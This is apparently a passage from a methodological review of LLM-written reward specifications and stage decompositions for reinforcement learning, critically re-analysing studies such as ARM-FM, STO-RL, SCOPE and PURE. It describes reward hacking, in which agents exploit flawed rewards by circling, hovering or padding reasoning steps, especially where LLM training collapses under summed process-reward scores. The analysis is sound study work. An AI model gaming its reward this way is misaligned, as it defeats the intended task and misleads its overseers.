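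The largest test covered 1,000 XLand-MiniGrid tasks. Open-weight models wrote the machines, code and instructions without human correction, and another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, judged whether the output was correct. Larger models did better. Mistral-Small was better at writing machines than at writing the labelling code, so a sound list of stages can come with faulty code for detecting when each stage is complete.

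The judge's verdict is weaker evidence than a trained agent's success. A judge can make the same mistake as the generator, especially if the two models are related. This judge was related to Qwen3-32B, one of the strongest generators. Running the code on recorded episodes with known outcomes would be a better check.

### What the optimality guarantee assumes

Creus Castanyer and colleagues also guarantee that the best policy for the machine's reward is the best policy for the original task, provided that no loop through the machine's states has a positive total reward and that the final reward is larger than everything the agent can collect before it. They state that their machines meet these conditions, but several of the machines printed in the paper don't.

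| Machine | Most it pays before the end, without loops | Final payment | Gain from one loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door Key | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| UnlockToUnlock | 0.6 | 0.3 or 1.0 | 0 |
| KeyCorridor | 0.55 | 0.5 | no loops |
| Minecraft-like world | 1.5 | 1.25 | no loops |
| Robot arm | 1.4 | 1.5 | up to 0.2 |

The robot machine gives a reward of 0.2 when the hand approaches the object and 0.4 when it grasps it. Dropping the object subtracts 0.4 and returns the machine to its first state, where the agent can get the 0.2 for approaching again. Without discounting, fifteen rounds of approaching, grasping and dropping add up to 3.0, more than the 2.9 for a complete run. The guarantee doesn't cover this machine, but the loop can't have dominated training, because the environment's own reward for success counteracts it and the machine raised success on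 most tasks.

The figures for the Minecraft-like world are based on the assumption that the machine gives each reward after its event. Read literally, however, the printed machine gives rewards for stone, iron and diamond only on a transition that those events never cause.

Even a machine that meets both conditions can change which policy is best, as one-time bonuses did in the earlier example of a room with a gap in the wall.

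Such bonuses can also make the agent take risks. Suppose a safe route earns only a final payment of 10, while another earns two bonuses of 1 but then misses the final payment one time in ten. Without discounting, the risky route earns an average of 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, so the agent prefers it. The proof sketch compares the bonuses to potential-based shaping, but such shaping would cancel them by the end of the run.

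The guarantee also requires the machine's final state to match the real goal. The KeyCorridor machine finishes when the red door opens, but the agent still has to reach the goal behind it, and only the environment's reward covers that step.

### Imprecise stages and misleading stages

In *SCOPE*, Lu, Seshadri and Suleman (2025) tested how much bad stages hurt performance in TextCraft, a text-only crafting game in which the agent gets a target item and a list of recipes. They showed GPT-5 fifty example runs and asked it to write code that divides a run into subgoals and tests whether each subgoal is complete.

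A small "manager" network first learns to propose these subgoals, and an "employee" network learns to reach them. The employee's reward comes from the completion test. The manager's reward depends on whether the pair makes the target item, and the manager can learn to propose different subgoals. The final score, the share of games in which the agent makes the target item, is separate from the subgoal reward.

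| Subgoals | Success rate |
|---|---|
| hand-made, with a manager that adapts | 0.58 |
| written by GPT-5, with a manager that adapts | 0.56 |
| none | 0.28 |
| hand-made, in a fixed sequence | 0.24 |
| written by GPT-5, a quarter of item names swapped | 0.09 |
| written by GPT-5, all item names swapped | 0.02 |

The hand-made subgoals were better by only two percentage points. If the test used all 1,000 runs that Lu and colleagues reserved for it, the standard error of that difference is about 2.2 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

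Their trapdoor example shows why an imprecise subgoal can do little harm. GPT-5's code sets subgoals of one log, then six planks, then the trapdoor. One log makes only four planks, but the agent can fetch another while working on the planks subgoal. A swapped name, however, can send the agent after an item the task doesn't need. Swapping a quarter of the names made the agent do much worse than it did with no subgoals.

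The fixed sequence also did slightly worse than using no subgoals, although a person had designed it and every subgoal was achievable. When the employee failed at one subgoal, the plan could not change. In this experiment, adapting the subgoals mattered far more than whether a person or a model had written them.

### Stages in the wrong order

In *STO-RL*, Gu, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared stages written by ChatGPT 5.0, Grok 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max. Their agents learned only from recorded runs. The language model received a map of a maze and assigned every open square to a numbered stage, so it supplied both the order of the stages and the label for each square. The reward for reaching the goal came from the environment.

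Some sequences included a dead end in the upper right of the maze as a stage. One placed it before the central area, which the agent has to cross to reach the dead end. The sequences from all four models still produced competitive success rates.

The default sequence from ChatGPT also includes the dead end, as the third of four stages, though Gu and colleagues don't mark it as faulty. The correct route through this maze goes directly from stage 2 to stage 4, which violates their theory's assumption that every successful run passes through all the stages in order.

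The agents probably coped because the stage rewards were differences in a potential. At step *t* of an episode with at most *T* steps, a state in stage *k* has the potential

Φ = −(t ÷ T) × (1 ÷ k).

The potential rises when the agent enters the dead end but falls again when it leaves, so the detour brings no lasting gain. Lu and colleagues' employee, by contrast, had to pursue whatever subgoal it received.

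The protection is incomplete because Gu and colleagues don't set the potential to 0 at the end of an episode. With their settings for this maze, T = 500 and γ = 0.999, an agent that runs out of time in the dead end is left with about −0.20, compared with −0.30 if it runs out of time in stage 2, on the correct route. An agent that can't reach the goal in time therefore does better by waiting in the dead end.

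Across 100 trials, the agent with the default sequence reached the goal 55% of the time. An agent that imitated the recorded runs and used the same generated stages succeeded 58% of the time but took longer on average. In a simpler U-shaped maze, the new method succeeded in 68% of trials, against 47% for the best baseline. The comparison of language models included no hand-made sequence, so it doesn't measure how much the dead end lowered the success rate.

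### Rewarding progress within a stage

A stage reward gives the agent no guidance until it completes the stage. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a score that also measures progress within a stage. GPT-4o divides a robot task into stages, then writes code to determine the current stage and a formula for progress within it. The overall score Φ is meant to be the number of completed stages plus the progress in the current one. The agent earns γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at each step, plus a bonus when the environment reports success.

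The experiments used two sets of simulated robot tasks, with five training runs per method, and measured success separately from the progress reward. The method did better than a language-model planner, a generated reward function for the whole task and, in nearly all cases, the experts' reward. On two hard tasks it succeeded almost every time, while the baselines succeeded less than 15% of the time.

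The agents did much worse when the reward at each step was Φ itself instead of the change in Φ. Success rose at first and then fell while the reward kept rising, which is reward hacking. Both versions used the same stages and progress code, so the difference came from how the reward was calculated from Φ.

The sample code for picking up and placing an object suggests how this can happen. During the grasping stage, it measures progress by the height of the robot's hand, even if the hand is empty. An empty hand held above the object can score up to about 1.69, but the finished task scores only 1. An agent that received this score at every step would get more reward by hovering than by finishing. If its reward were instead the change in score, with the new score discounted by γ = 0.99, hovering would give about −0.017 per step. Zhang and colleagues don't trace which behaviour produced the extra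 reward in their test, so this explanation is only a possibility.

Potential-based payment made the faulty score much safer, but it couldn't have corrected a faulty success test. The environment supplied that test.

### Ranking runs instead of choosing payments

In *RLAF*, Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025) use an automaton only to decide which of two runs is better, so they don't have to choose reward values. A network learns a reward function from many such comparisons, and the agent trains on that function. People supply the labels and the automaton, although Alinejad and colleagues note that software can also translate ordinary language into an automaton.

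One scoring rule multiplies the number of stages completed in order by a large weight, then subtracts a small weight times the distance to the next stage. Suppose these weights are 100 and 1. A run that ends holding the key, eight squares from the door, scores 92. A run that ends one square from the key scores −1, so the first run ranks higher. Doubling both weights wouldn't change the ranking, and the designer doesn't have to decide exactly what a key is worth.

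The ranking can still be wrong. In grid worlds, the distance ignores walls, so when two runs both end with the key, the rule can rank one higher because it ends closer to the door, even though a wall blocks the way.

Another scoring rule sums a learned value for each step's transition in the automaton, including steps that stay in the same state. If these values are positive, a slow run can outscore a fast one unless the method compares runs of equal length.

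Alinejad and colleagues report that their method outperforms reward machines and methods based on temporal logic, and that its scores correlate strongly with task completion. They also prove that the learned policy is nearly optimal if the rankings are consistent with the task, the network can represent a suitable reward and the agent explores enough. A wrong label or a missing stage would make the rankings inconsistent with the task.

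### Keeping the decomposition with the highest return

In *Skill-Latent Rewards*, Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2026) have a language model propose several decompositions. They train an agent with each and keep the decomposition that gives the highest average return. On Door Key, three stages (key, door, goal) did better than five stages that added walking to the key and walking to the door, and better than only the instruction to go to the goal.

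The effect of this selection depends on whether the return included stage rewards. If it did, a decomposition could be selected for having more stages or easier ones. With a reward of 1 per stage, for example, a complete five-stage run would earn 5 and a complete three-stage run would earn 3, even if the five-stage run took longer.

Shoaeinaeini and Harrison don't state outright which reward they used to choose the decomposition. It was probably the environment's, because they choose the decomposition before a language model writes the stage-based reward, and the comparison includes an agent with no stages. In Door Key, the environment's reward measures whether the agent reaches the goal and how quickly, so selecting on it favours decompositions that help with the task. But this selection would not detect a stage test that happens to work on the training maps and fails elsewhere.

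After the selection, a vision-language model identifies the current stage from an image. It is trained on labels that hand-written rules derive from the simulator's state. If the agent opened the door and then dropped the key, these rules wrongly labelled the stage "pick up the key" again. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison report that the trained model correctly predicted "go to the goal" here. A reward machine would avoid this error because its state would record that the door had been opened.

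A language model then writes formulas for judging each action in its current stage. A network uses the results to predict the run's return, and the agent's reward at each step is the change in that prediction.

Over four training runs on Door Key, this agent learned faster than all the baselines, although agents trained only on the environment's reward sometimes ended up about 5% ahead. On a two-door task, it had the highest return and success rate over three runs. Two baselines failed numerically in two of those runs and another did so in all three, so only an agent trained on the environment's reward can be compared with it across all three runs.

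### Selection and unreported failures

All of these studies have some measure of the task besides the stage reward, but they say much less about decompositions that failed.

| Study | Who supplied the events | Measure of the task | Failed decompositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues | the environment | the environment's reward | the algorithm can detect and replace some |
| Creus Castanyer and colleagues | a language model, as code | the environment's reward or task success | human corrections described, and a model judged 1,000 specifications |
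| Lu and colleagues | a language model, as code | making the target item | only deliberately damaged ones |
| Gu and colleagues | a language model, as a list of squares | reaching the goal | two faulty sequences printed |
| Zhang and colleagues | a language model, as code | task success | none described |
| Alinejad and colleagues | people | task completion | not applicable, since people supply the automaton |
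| Shoaeinaeini and Harrison | hand-written rules, then a model trained on them | return and task success | one losing decomposition shown |

Publishing only the specifications that worked makes the method look more reliable than it is. Suppose a model writes a usable decomposition 30% of the time, and researchers try up to five for each task. They will find a usable one for about 83% of tasks (1 − 0.7⁵). A reader who sees only the successes could easily conclude that a single attempt usually works. If the researchers also leave out the tasks where all five attempts failed, the reader will see no failures at all.

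Choosing the decomposition with the highest score also overestimates its true success rate. If ten decompositions each have a true success rate of 60%, and each measurement has a standard error of 10 points, the highest of the ten scores will average about 75% by luck alone. Testing the winner again with new random seeds would remove this bias, and testing it on new maps would also show whether its labelling code depends on the old ones.

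Human corrections have a similar effect. In the robot tasks, a person rescaled the rewards before the final experiment. This is a sensible way to build a working agent, but the result then reflects both the model's work and the person's. To measure the model alone, researchers could fix the prompt in advance, train agents on every specification the model produces, and report each one's success rate, including those whose code doesn't run.

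## Audits of generated rewards and tests of human reviewers

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a new reward function for each training run from a fixed prompt, and nobody corrected the code by hand. If the code crashed, the model got up to three more attempts. The 13 environments were nine MiniGrid tasks, two simulated arms that reach for a target, and two simulated robots that run or hop. Most results come from ten runs per condition. For the grid and reaching tasks, the score is the share of the last 100 training episodes in which the agent completed the task. The environment determines whether the task is complete, so the score measures performance on the true task.

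The generated functions are ordinary Python code, not reward machines. They can store information between steps, so they can give the reward for the key only once, but this isn't guaranteed.

### How the generated code failed

Wang and colleagues read the functions and found that one of the most damaging faults was "reward flooding", in which small payments on every step outweigh the reward for the task. In one case on the 8×8 version of Door Key, the function paid 0.02 for each forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, moving forward forever is worth

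0.02 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 2,

while reaching the goal is worth at most 1. Even an agent that spends every third step turning would earn about 1.3. The simulated bicycle that rode in circles had the same kind of reward almost thirty years earlier.

Another common fault was misreading the environment. MiniGrid numbers its actions, with 0 for turning left and 2 for moving forward, but some functions treated the numbers as directions. Others used data fields that the documentation doesn't mention. In stage-specification terms, this is a fault in the labelling function, because the code responds to the wrong event. When the prompt described every action and field, all the functions that Wang and colleagues evaluated passed an automated check for such errors.

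A rarer fault was weak shaping, where the bonuses are too small to guide the agent. It is hard to tell apart from an ordinary failure to learn. The audit was qualitative, so it shows which faults recur but does not reliably show how often each one occurs.

No category covers stages in the wrong order. These tasks would rarely expose that fault, since the agent must get the key before it can open a locked door, whatever the reward function.

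### Success with and without generated rewards

The table gives average success rates in percent. "Revised" means the model could rewrite its function up to three times after short trial runs.

| Task | No shaping | One attempt | Revised | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
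| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |
| MultiRoom | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Two-joint arm | 65.0 | 77.0 | 73.7 | 75.4 |
| Seven-joint arm | 6.5 | 7.5 | 12.8 | 8.0 |

Generated rewards helped most on the larger Door Key map, where an agent without them almost never succeeded. On LavaGap, where the agent has to get past lava, the first attempt did worse than no shaping by about 2.7 standard errors. The difference is probably real, although it is one of many comparisons in the table. Hand-written rewards can also mislead the agent, and on FourRooms they had the lowest average of the four conditions.

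Success for one attempt on DoorKey-8×8 averaged 58.3%, but a typical agent did much better or much worse. The standard deviation across runs was 47 points, close to the largest possible for that average, so most reward functions must have worked nearly always or hardly ever. Wang and colleagues confirmed this by training five agents on each of five functions. The choice of function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success (95% interval 66% to 100%). A designer who uses a single generated function on this task therefore has roughly even odds of getting one that works, and repeating the training with the same function won't help much.

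### What made revision work

In each round of revision, an agent trains for 500 episodes on the current reward function. If it succeeds less than 95% of the time, the model receives its old code, the success rate, the average reward and any automatic warnings. One warning flags reward hacking if the average reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%. Another flags weak shaping if the average reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%.

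In one Door Key run, the first reward function gave the agent 0.01 for every step it held the key. Holding the key forever would earn up to 1, as much as reaching the goal. The agent succeeded in 29% of its trial episodes. Success rose to 67% and then 78% with the next two versions. With the final function, which had no such bonus, the agent reached 99% success after full training.

Several controls tested which part of the procedure mattered. The first two rows give the agent as many episodes as revision used in total.

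| Condition | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping, longer training | 4.7 | 12.9 |
| One attempt, longer training | 57.9 | 54.8 |
| Best of three separate attempts | 92.3 | 60.1 |
| Revision with scores only | 68.6 | 11.5 |
| Revision with scores and fixed warnings | 87.6 | 70.7 |
| Revision with scores, fixed warnings and automatic warnings | 97.6 | 86.7 |

The fixed warnings are a short list of common faults, including a warning against giving reward on every step, and are the same in every round. Adding this list to the scores recovered 19 of the 29 points lost on Door Key and 59 of the 75 lost on KeyCorridor. The remaining differences, 10 and 16 points, could be due to chance. Much of the benefit therefore came from general advice about reward design, which a designer could just as well include in the first prompt.

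Wang and colleagues also tested this by giving three models a full description of the environment and the same advice from the start, then measuring what revision added.

| Model | Task | First attempt | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2 | 94.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1 | 46.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1 | 99.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2 | 99.9 |
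| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7 | 77.9 |

None of the six differences is statistically significant after correcting for six tests, but with only ten runs per row, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit from revision. With Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, for example, revision improved four runs and left the other six unchanged. The test compares this result with all 16 ways of assigning plus and minus signs to the four changes. Two of these, all plus and all minus, are as extreme as the observed result, so the p-value is 2/16 = 0.125, the lowest possible with four changes. Multiplying by six gives 0.75, the value in the paper. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that revision helps a well-informed model.

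In a simpler search, Haiku wrote two functions, revised the better one twice without automatic warnings, and kept the best of the four. With the same number of model calls and training episodes, success averaged 98.4% on Door Key and 61.7% on KeyCorridor. Both averages are higher than those for revision with warnings, though again the differences could be due to chance.

### When the hacking detector is wrong

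Wang and colleagues also removed the warning rules one at a time, with three runs per setting. Without the reward-hacking rule, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%. They suggest that the rule had raised false alarms early in training, when a good reward function can produce plenty of reward before the agent completes the task, and that these warnings led the model to rewrite working code.

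That may be right, but another result from the same test casts doubt on it. A third rule, which warns that learning has stalled, can fire only after more than 1,000 trial episodes, and the trials had only 500. Removing it therefore changed nothing in the procedure, yet success on KeyCorridor fell from 71% to 18%. If that 53-point drop was due to chance, the 29-point rise could be too.

The running and hopping robots provide clearer evidence of false alarms. These tasks have no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero however well the robot moved. The reward-hacking rule, which compares reward with success, therefore fired in every round, and the model kept removing useful parts of its reward. The hopping robot ended with an average return of 525 on the environment's usual reward, compared with 882 for a robot that trained on that reward for the same total number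 of episodes. Wang and colleagues then replaced the rule with one based on the trend in return. The false alarms stopped, but the generated rewards still brought no reliable gain.

### Testing rewards on agents of different skill

A good reward can also score poorly in a trial run because the agent is not yet skilled enough to benefit from it. In a test by Wang and colleagues, with only three runs at each length, extending the trials from 500 to 800 episodes raised success on KeyCorridor from 40% to 100%.

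*RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests candidate rewards on copies of the same agent. At several points in training, it copies the agent, trains each copy briefly on a different reward, and compares the copies on the same measure of the task. The copies start with the same skills, so a lucky start can't make one reward look better than another.

The main task, FrankaCabinet, uses a simulated robot arm and three candidate rewards. Early in training, the comparison either had no stable winner or favoured a reward that gives frequent guidance. Later, a different reward won consistently. This suggested starting with the guiding reward and then switching to one that follows the task more closely. The table gives average success rates over eight runs.

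| Schedule | Peak success | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward from the start | 21.5% | 2.2% |
| Short warm-up, then task reward | 38.9% | 16.3% |
| Warm-up twice as long | 23.3% | 8.9% |

The results varied a lot between runs, so Wu and colleagues claim only that a short warm-up is a good default for this set of rewards. Under all three schedules, the agent also lost much of its peak performance by the end, which the best score alone would not show.

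They repeated the test with two sets of rewards written by language models. The same short warm-up raised peak success from 14.5% to 20.7% with one set and from 21.1% to 63.9% with the other. Schedules chosen on separate runs reached 29.8% and 80.0%, respectively, so no fixed warm-up was best for both sets.

Brief comparisons can miss reward hacking. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded their robot with the progress score itself at each step, success rose before it fell. The reward would have passed a comparison that ended during the rise.

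### Reading and writing temporal logic

A common argument for formal stages is that people can check them before any agent trains. The review *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates five kinds of evidence about a generated reward: it has the right format, it runs, it means what the designer intended, it leads to the intended behaviour after training, and it has a structural guarantee, such as the one for potential-based shaping. Software can easily check format and execution. But in the test with three models, every function that Wang and colleagues evaluated passed those checks, and average success still ranged from 46.5% to 99.9%. Human reviewers are supposed to catch the errors of meaning that software misses.

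Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, tested how well people understand LTL. They began the project after a speaker at a research talk made a mistake introducing the logic and nobody in the audience noticed. First, 90 students wrote and answered questions, which the researchers used to design later surveys. The later groups were 57 students from the same logic course, 29 researchers who had used LTL, and 11 more students who explained their reasoning aloud.

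The students got 23% to 24% of the answers wrong when translating formulas into English, and the researchers got 15% wrong. Writing formulas from English sentences was harder, and both student groups got 47% wrong and the researchers 28%. The formulas were short and mostly described three coloured lights.

The most common error in writing formulas was to leave out "always". For example, a designer who wants the agent never to touch lava might write ¬lava instead of G ¬lava. The shorter formula covers only the first step, so an agent that doesn't start on lava satisfies it even if it walks through lava later.

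Many people also misread "until". Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 in the last group thought that p U q could be true even if q never happens. Someone with this belief might write "stay out of the room until the light turns green" as ¬room U green. If the light never turns green, an agent that stays outside still violates the formula, so the specification is over-rigid.

*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, extended the surveys to the version of LTL for finite sequences. One group of respondents came mainly from a research symposium on that logic. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers, including those for a third task, judging whether a particular run satisfies a formula.

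| Group | People | Judging a run | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symposium researchers | 24 | 8 | 20 | 34 |
| Students of autonomous agents, 2023 | 22 | 2 | 16 | 21 |
| Students of autonomous agents, 2024 | 18 | 3 | 16 | 25 |
| Embedded-systems students, before a lecture on LTL | 31 | 27 | 48 | 66 |
| Embedded-systems students, after the lecture | 24 | 20 | 39 | 63 |

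The groups answered different sets of questions, and many of the researchers had only 15 minutes, so the rows can't be used to rank the groups by ability. In every group, however, writing formulas was the hardest of the three tasks and judging runs was the easiest.

One question asked for a formula that makes a red light come on exactly once. Fourteen people, some of them from the symposium, wrote a version of

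F (red ∧ X G ¬red),

where X means "at the next step". It requires a last red step but allows any number of earlier ones. Used for the car that must visit a petrol station exactly once, the same formula would accept a car that stopped there ten times.

### Spotting a specification that allows failure

A reviewer checking a reward specification has to decide whether every behaviour that satisfies it also does the task, which is harder than paraphrasing a formula. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well 62 people, most without training in formal methods, could do this. The specifications used signal temporal logic, which adds numerical conditions and time limits, so a rule can require a robot to keep a certain distance from an opponent for the first ten steps.

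Each person saw 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. For each case, they had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, no plan could meet it, or some plan could meet it and still lose.

Participants answered correctly 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would have scored 33%, but answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the 60 specifications in the pool were valid.

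Participants usually recognised valid specifications, but they were wrong more often than right when a specification allowed a losing plan, the kind of flaw that leads to reward hacking.

Experience with formal methods helped only a little. The 13 participants who knew the subject well were very confident whether or not they were right. Showing the specification as indented English text or a decision tree instead of the raw formula made no significant difference, although people preferred the text. Siu and colleagues also searched the literature from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 papers that called temporal-logic specifications interpretable, none of which had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

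In a follow-up, *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve the reviews by making people work through examples. In a similar game, each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications valid or invalid. Two of the three groups had to draw three winning runs before calling a specification valid, or one losing run before calling it invalid. One of these two groups also had software that checked whether each run met the specification.

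| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No examples required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Examples required | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Examples required and checked | 67% | 40 minutes |

People took nearly twice as long with the examples, and the differences in accuracy weren't significant. With at most 18 people per group, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with 45% in the first study, but guessing between two answers already gives 50%. In the group without software checks, about a third of the runs people drew didn't meet the specification.

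Three winning runs are also poor evidence that no losing run exists. One participant took a more promising approach by imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and looking for a way it could do so within the rules. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could find such edge cases and show them to the reviewer.

### Translating ordinary language into logic

If people write poor formulas, a language model could write the formulas instead, but its success depends heavily on whether it must also choose the propositions. English and Walker (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, found that translation systems scored almost perfectly on existing benchmarks, which test only the logical structure. The systems were much worse at connecting the formula to the states of a particular environment.

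*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) measured this difficulty. Each model received a list of propositions, and a formula counted as correct only if it had the same meaning as the reference. GPT-4o got 8.3% right without examples and 14.7% with five. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 15.4% with examples, and the paper's own system got 27.8%. The main error was using propositions that weren't on the list. With examples, 78.2% of GPT-4o's formulas were grammatically valid, so most of its errors would pass a syntax check. Both language models date from 2024, and newer ones may do much better.

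A test from August 2026, *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), had better results. Current models translated most of its requirements perfectly or nearly so after seeing a few examples. But a small number of requirements caused repeated errors across models, and these weren't always the ones that people had rated as difficult. In one, the models often reversed an if-then condition. Suppose the rule is that a robot must stop whenever an alarm sounds:

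G (alarm → stop).

The reversed formula, G (stop → alarm), lets the robot stop only during an alarm. A robot can satisfy it by never stopping, and the two formulas look similar to a hurried reader.

A model translating English into signal temporal logic must also choose numbers and time limits. *ReasonSTL* (2026) trains a model for this translation but describes it as a drafting assistant for experts. Its formulas can be too strict or too permissive, and one English requirement may have several reasonable translations. The paper therefore recommends expert review, but Siu and Hurley's experiments give little reason to expect that reading a formula will reveal a subtle error.

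*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't require users to read formulas. The program keeps a large set of candidate formulas and shows the user example runs to label as acceptable or not. Each label removes every candidate that disagrees with it. The surveys by Greenman and colleagues partly support this approach, because people made fewer mistakes about single runs than about whole formulas. But the surveys gave people the formula, while this method asks users to judge a run against their own intention. Candidates that agree on every labelled run also remain indistinguishable, like the machines that fit the same coffee-and-mail recordings.

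### Human review and trained agents

None of these user studies trained an agent on a specification that a reviewer had wrongly approved. They measure how often people miss a flaw, but some flaws may never affect what an agent learns. In the capture-the-flag game, for example, a specification might allow a losing plan that an agent would have no reason to choose.

Wang and colleagues found flaws that mattered by training agents, but they didn't first ask independent reviewers to look for those flaws, so we don't know whether reviewers would have caught them. ARM-FM allows human correction, but that doesn't show whether people would spot such flaws either, and its 1,000-task test used another model as the judge. A reviewer might well accept a reward of 0.02 per forward step as a harmless way to encourage exploration. Occasional circling would also look harmless in a few sample runs, but training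 made it the agent's main behaviour.

Wang and colleagues released their generated functions with the results of each training run, so much of the material for a direct test already exists. Researchers could ask people to predict which functions would fail, with and without seeing example runs, and compare the predictions with the recorded success rates. They could then train new agents for longer on the functions that reviewers approved, measuring task success separately from the reward, to find exploits that the original agents missed.

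## Reports on step-by-step rewards in language model training

A language model can also be the agent that receives the staged reward. The stages can be the steps of a written solution, the milestones of a long software task, or the items of a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this setup in the usual terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and each action adds one token, which is a word or part of a word. Most training gives no reward until the response ends.

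This state already contains the whole history, so the reward doesn't need a machine to track which steps the model has taken. The labelling function is the hard part. A few lines of code can check whether an agent is holding a key, but not whether a step in a proof is correct, so another language model often has to judge that.

### Scoring each step of a solution

The early case for rewarding steps came from mathematics. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on every step with feedback on the final answer alone. Both gave similar rates of wrong answers, but step feedback, or a learned reward model that imitated it, made faulty reasoning much rarer in solutions with correct answers. The share of these solutions with faulty reasoning fell to 3.4%, from 14.0% for the previous best system.

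OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps to train a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a solution. For each of 500 competition problems, the researchers sampled 1,860 solutions and used the network to select one. The selected solution was correct for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% using a network trained only on final answers and 69.6% using the most common answer.

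They used the scores to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. The model therefore had no incentive to reward hack by writing flawed steps that the network would score highly.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had tried process reward models while developing its reasoning model R1 and had set them aside. It gave three reasons:

- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
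- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and people can't label enough steps by hand.
- A learned reward model inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra computing power and complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek still considered such models useful for ranking finished answers. Its report is evidence of what an experienced team decided, but it doesn't establish how often the hacking occurs because DeepSeek published no measurements of it. R1's reasoning training relied mainly on rules that check the final answer, and this became a common approach.

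In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that process reward models, which score each step, are often better at selecting an answer than models that score only the whole solution. Their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where noisy step scores can lead to severe reward hacking.

### Adding up the scores or taking the lowest

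Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trace much of this hacking to the way training combines the scores. When researchers use a process reward model to choose among solutions, they usually judge each solution by its weakest step, but reinforcement learning adds the scores. The paper's method, PURE, judges solutions by their weakest step during training too.

Without discounting, the usual rule credits a step with its own score plus all later scores. PURE gives the weakest step and every step before it the weakest step's score, and gives later steps 0.

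| Step | Score | Credit when adding | Credit by weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Calculate, with a mistake | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| State the answer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Adding the scores encourages planning and discourages calculating, even though the plan led to a wrong answer. The model can learn to plan at length and never solve the problem. The next table compares whole responses.

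| Response | Sum | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|
| Plan, mistake, answer | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Plan, correct calculation (0.8), correct answer (0.8) | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Four planning steps, then the same mistake and answer | 3.3 | −0.5 |
| Four planning steps and no solution | 3.6 | 0.9 |

When the step scores are added, three more planning steps are enough to raise the wrong solution's score above the correct one's, but they make no difference when only the weakest step counts. The last row still scores slightly higher than the correct solution because the network gives none of its steps a low score. So the new rule removes the gain from padding but can't correct a network that scores plans higher than solutions.

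PURE approximates the minimum by giving low scores much more weight. With the published setting, the mistake in the example gets over 99.9% of the weight.

Cheng and colleagues trained three small models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. They recorded whether the final answers were correct, even in runs that trained only on step scores, so they could compare the specified reward with the true task. When they rewarded the sum of the step scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average over five mathematics tests had dropped to around 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. When they rewarded only the lowest step score, the same model reached 49.3%, about the same as the 48.3% it reached with rewards for correct final answers alone. Using the lowest score also took only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy as final-answer rewards.

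Adding answer checks for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%. Most of that gain comes from one test, AMC23, which has only 40 problems. Without AMC23, the averages are 45.4% for step scores, 45.3% for answer checks and 46.0% for the two combined. A stronger reason to add the checks is that they kept training stable.

Several exploits remained or appeared in other versions of the method:

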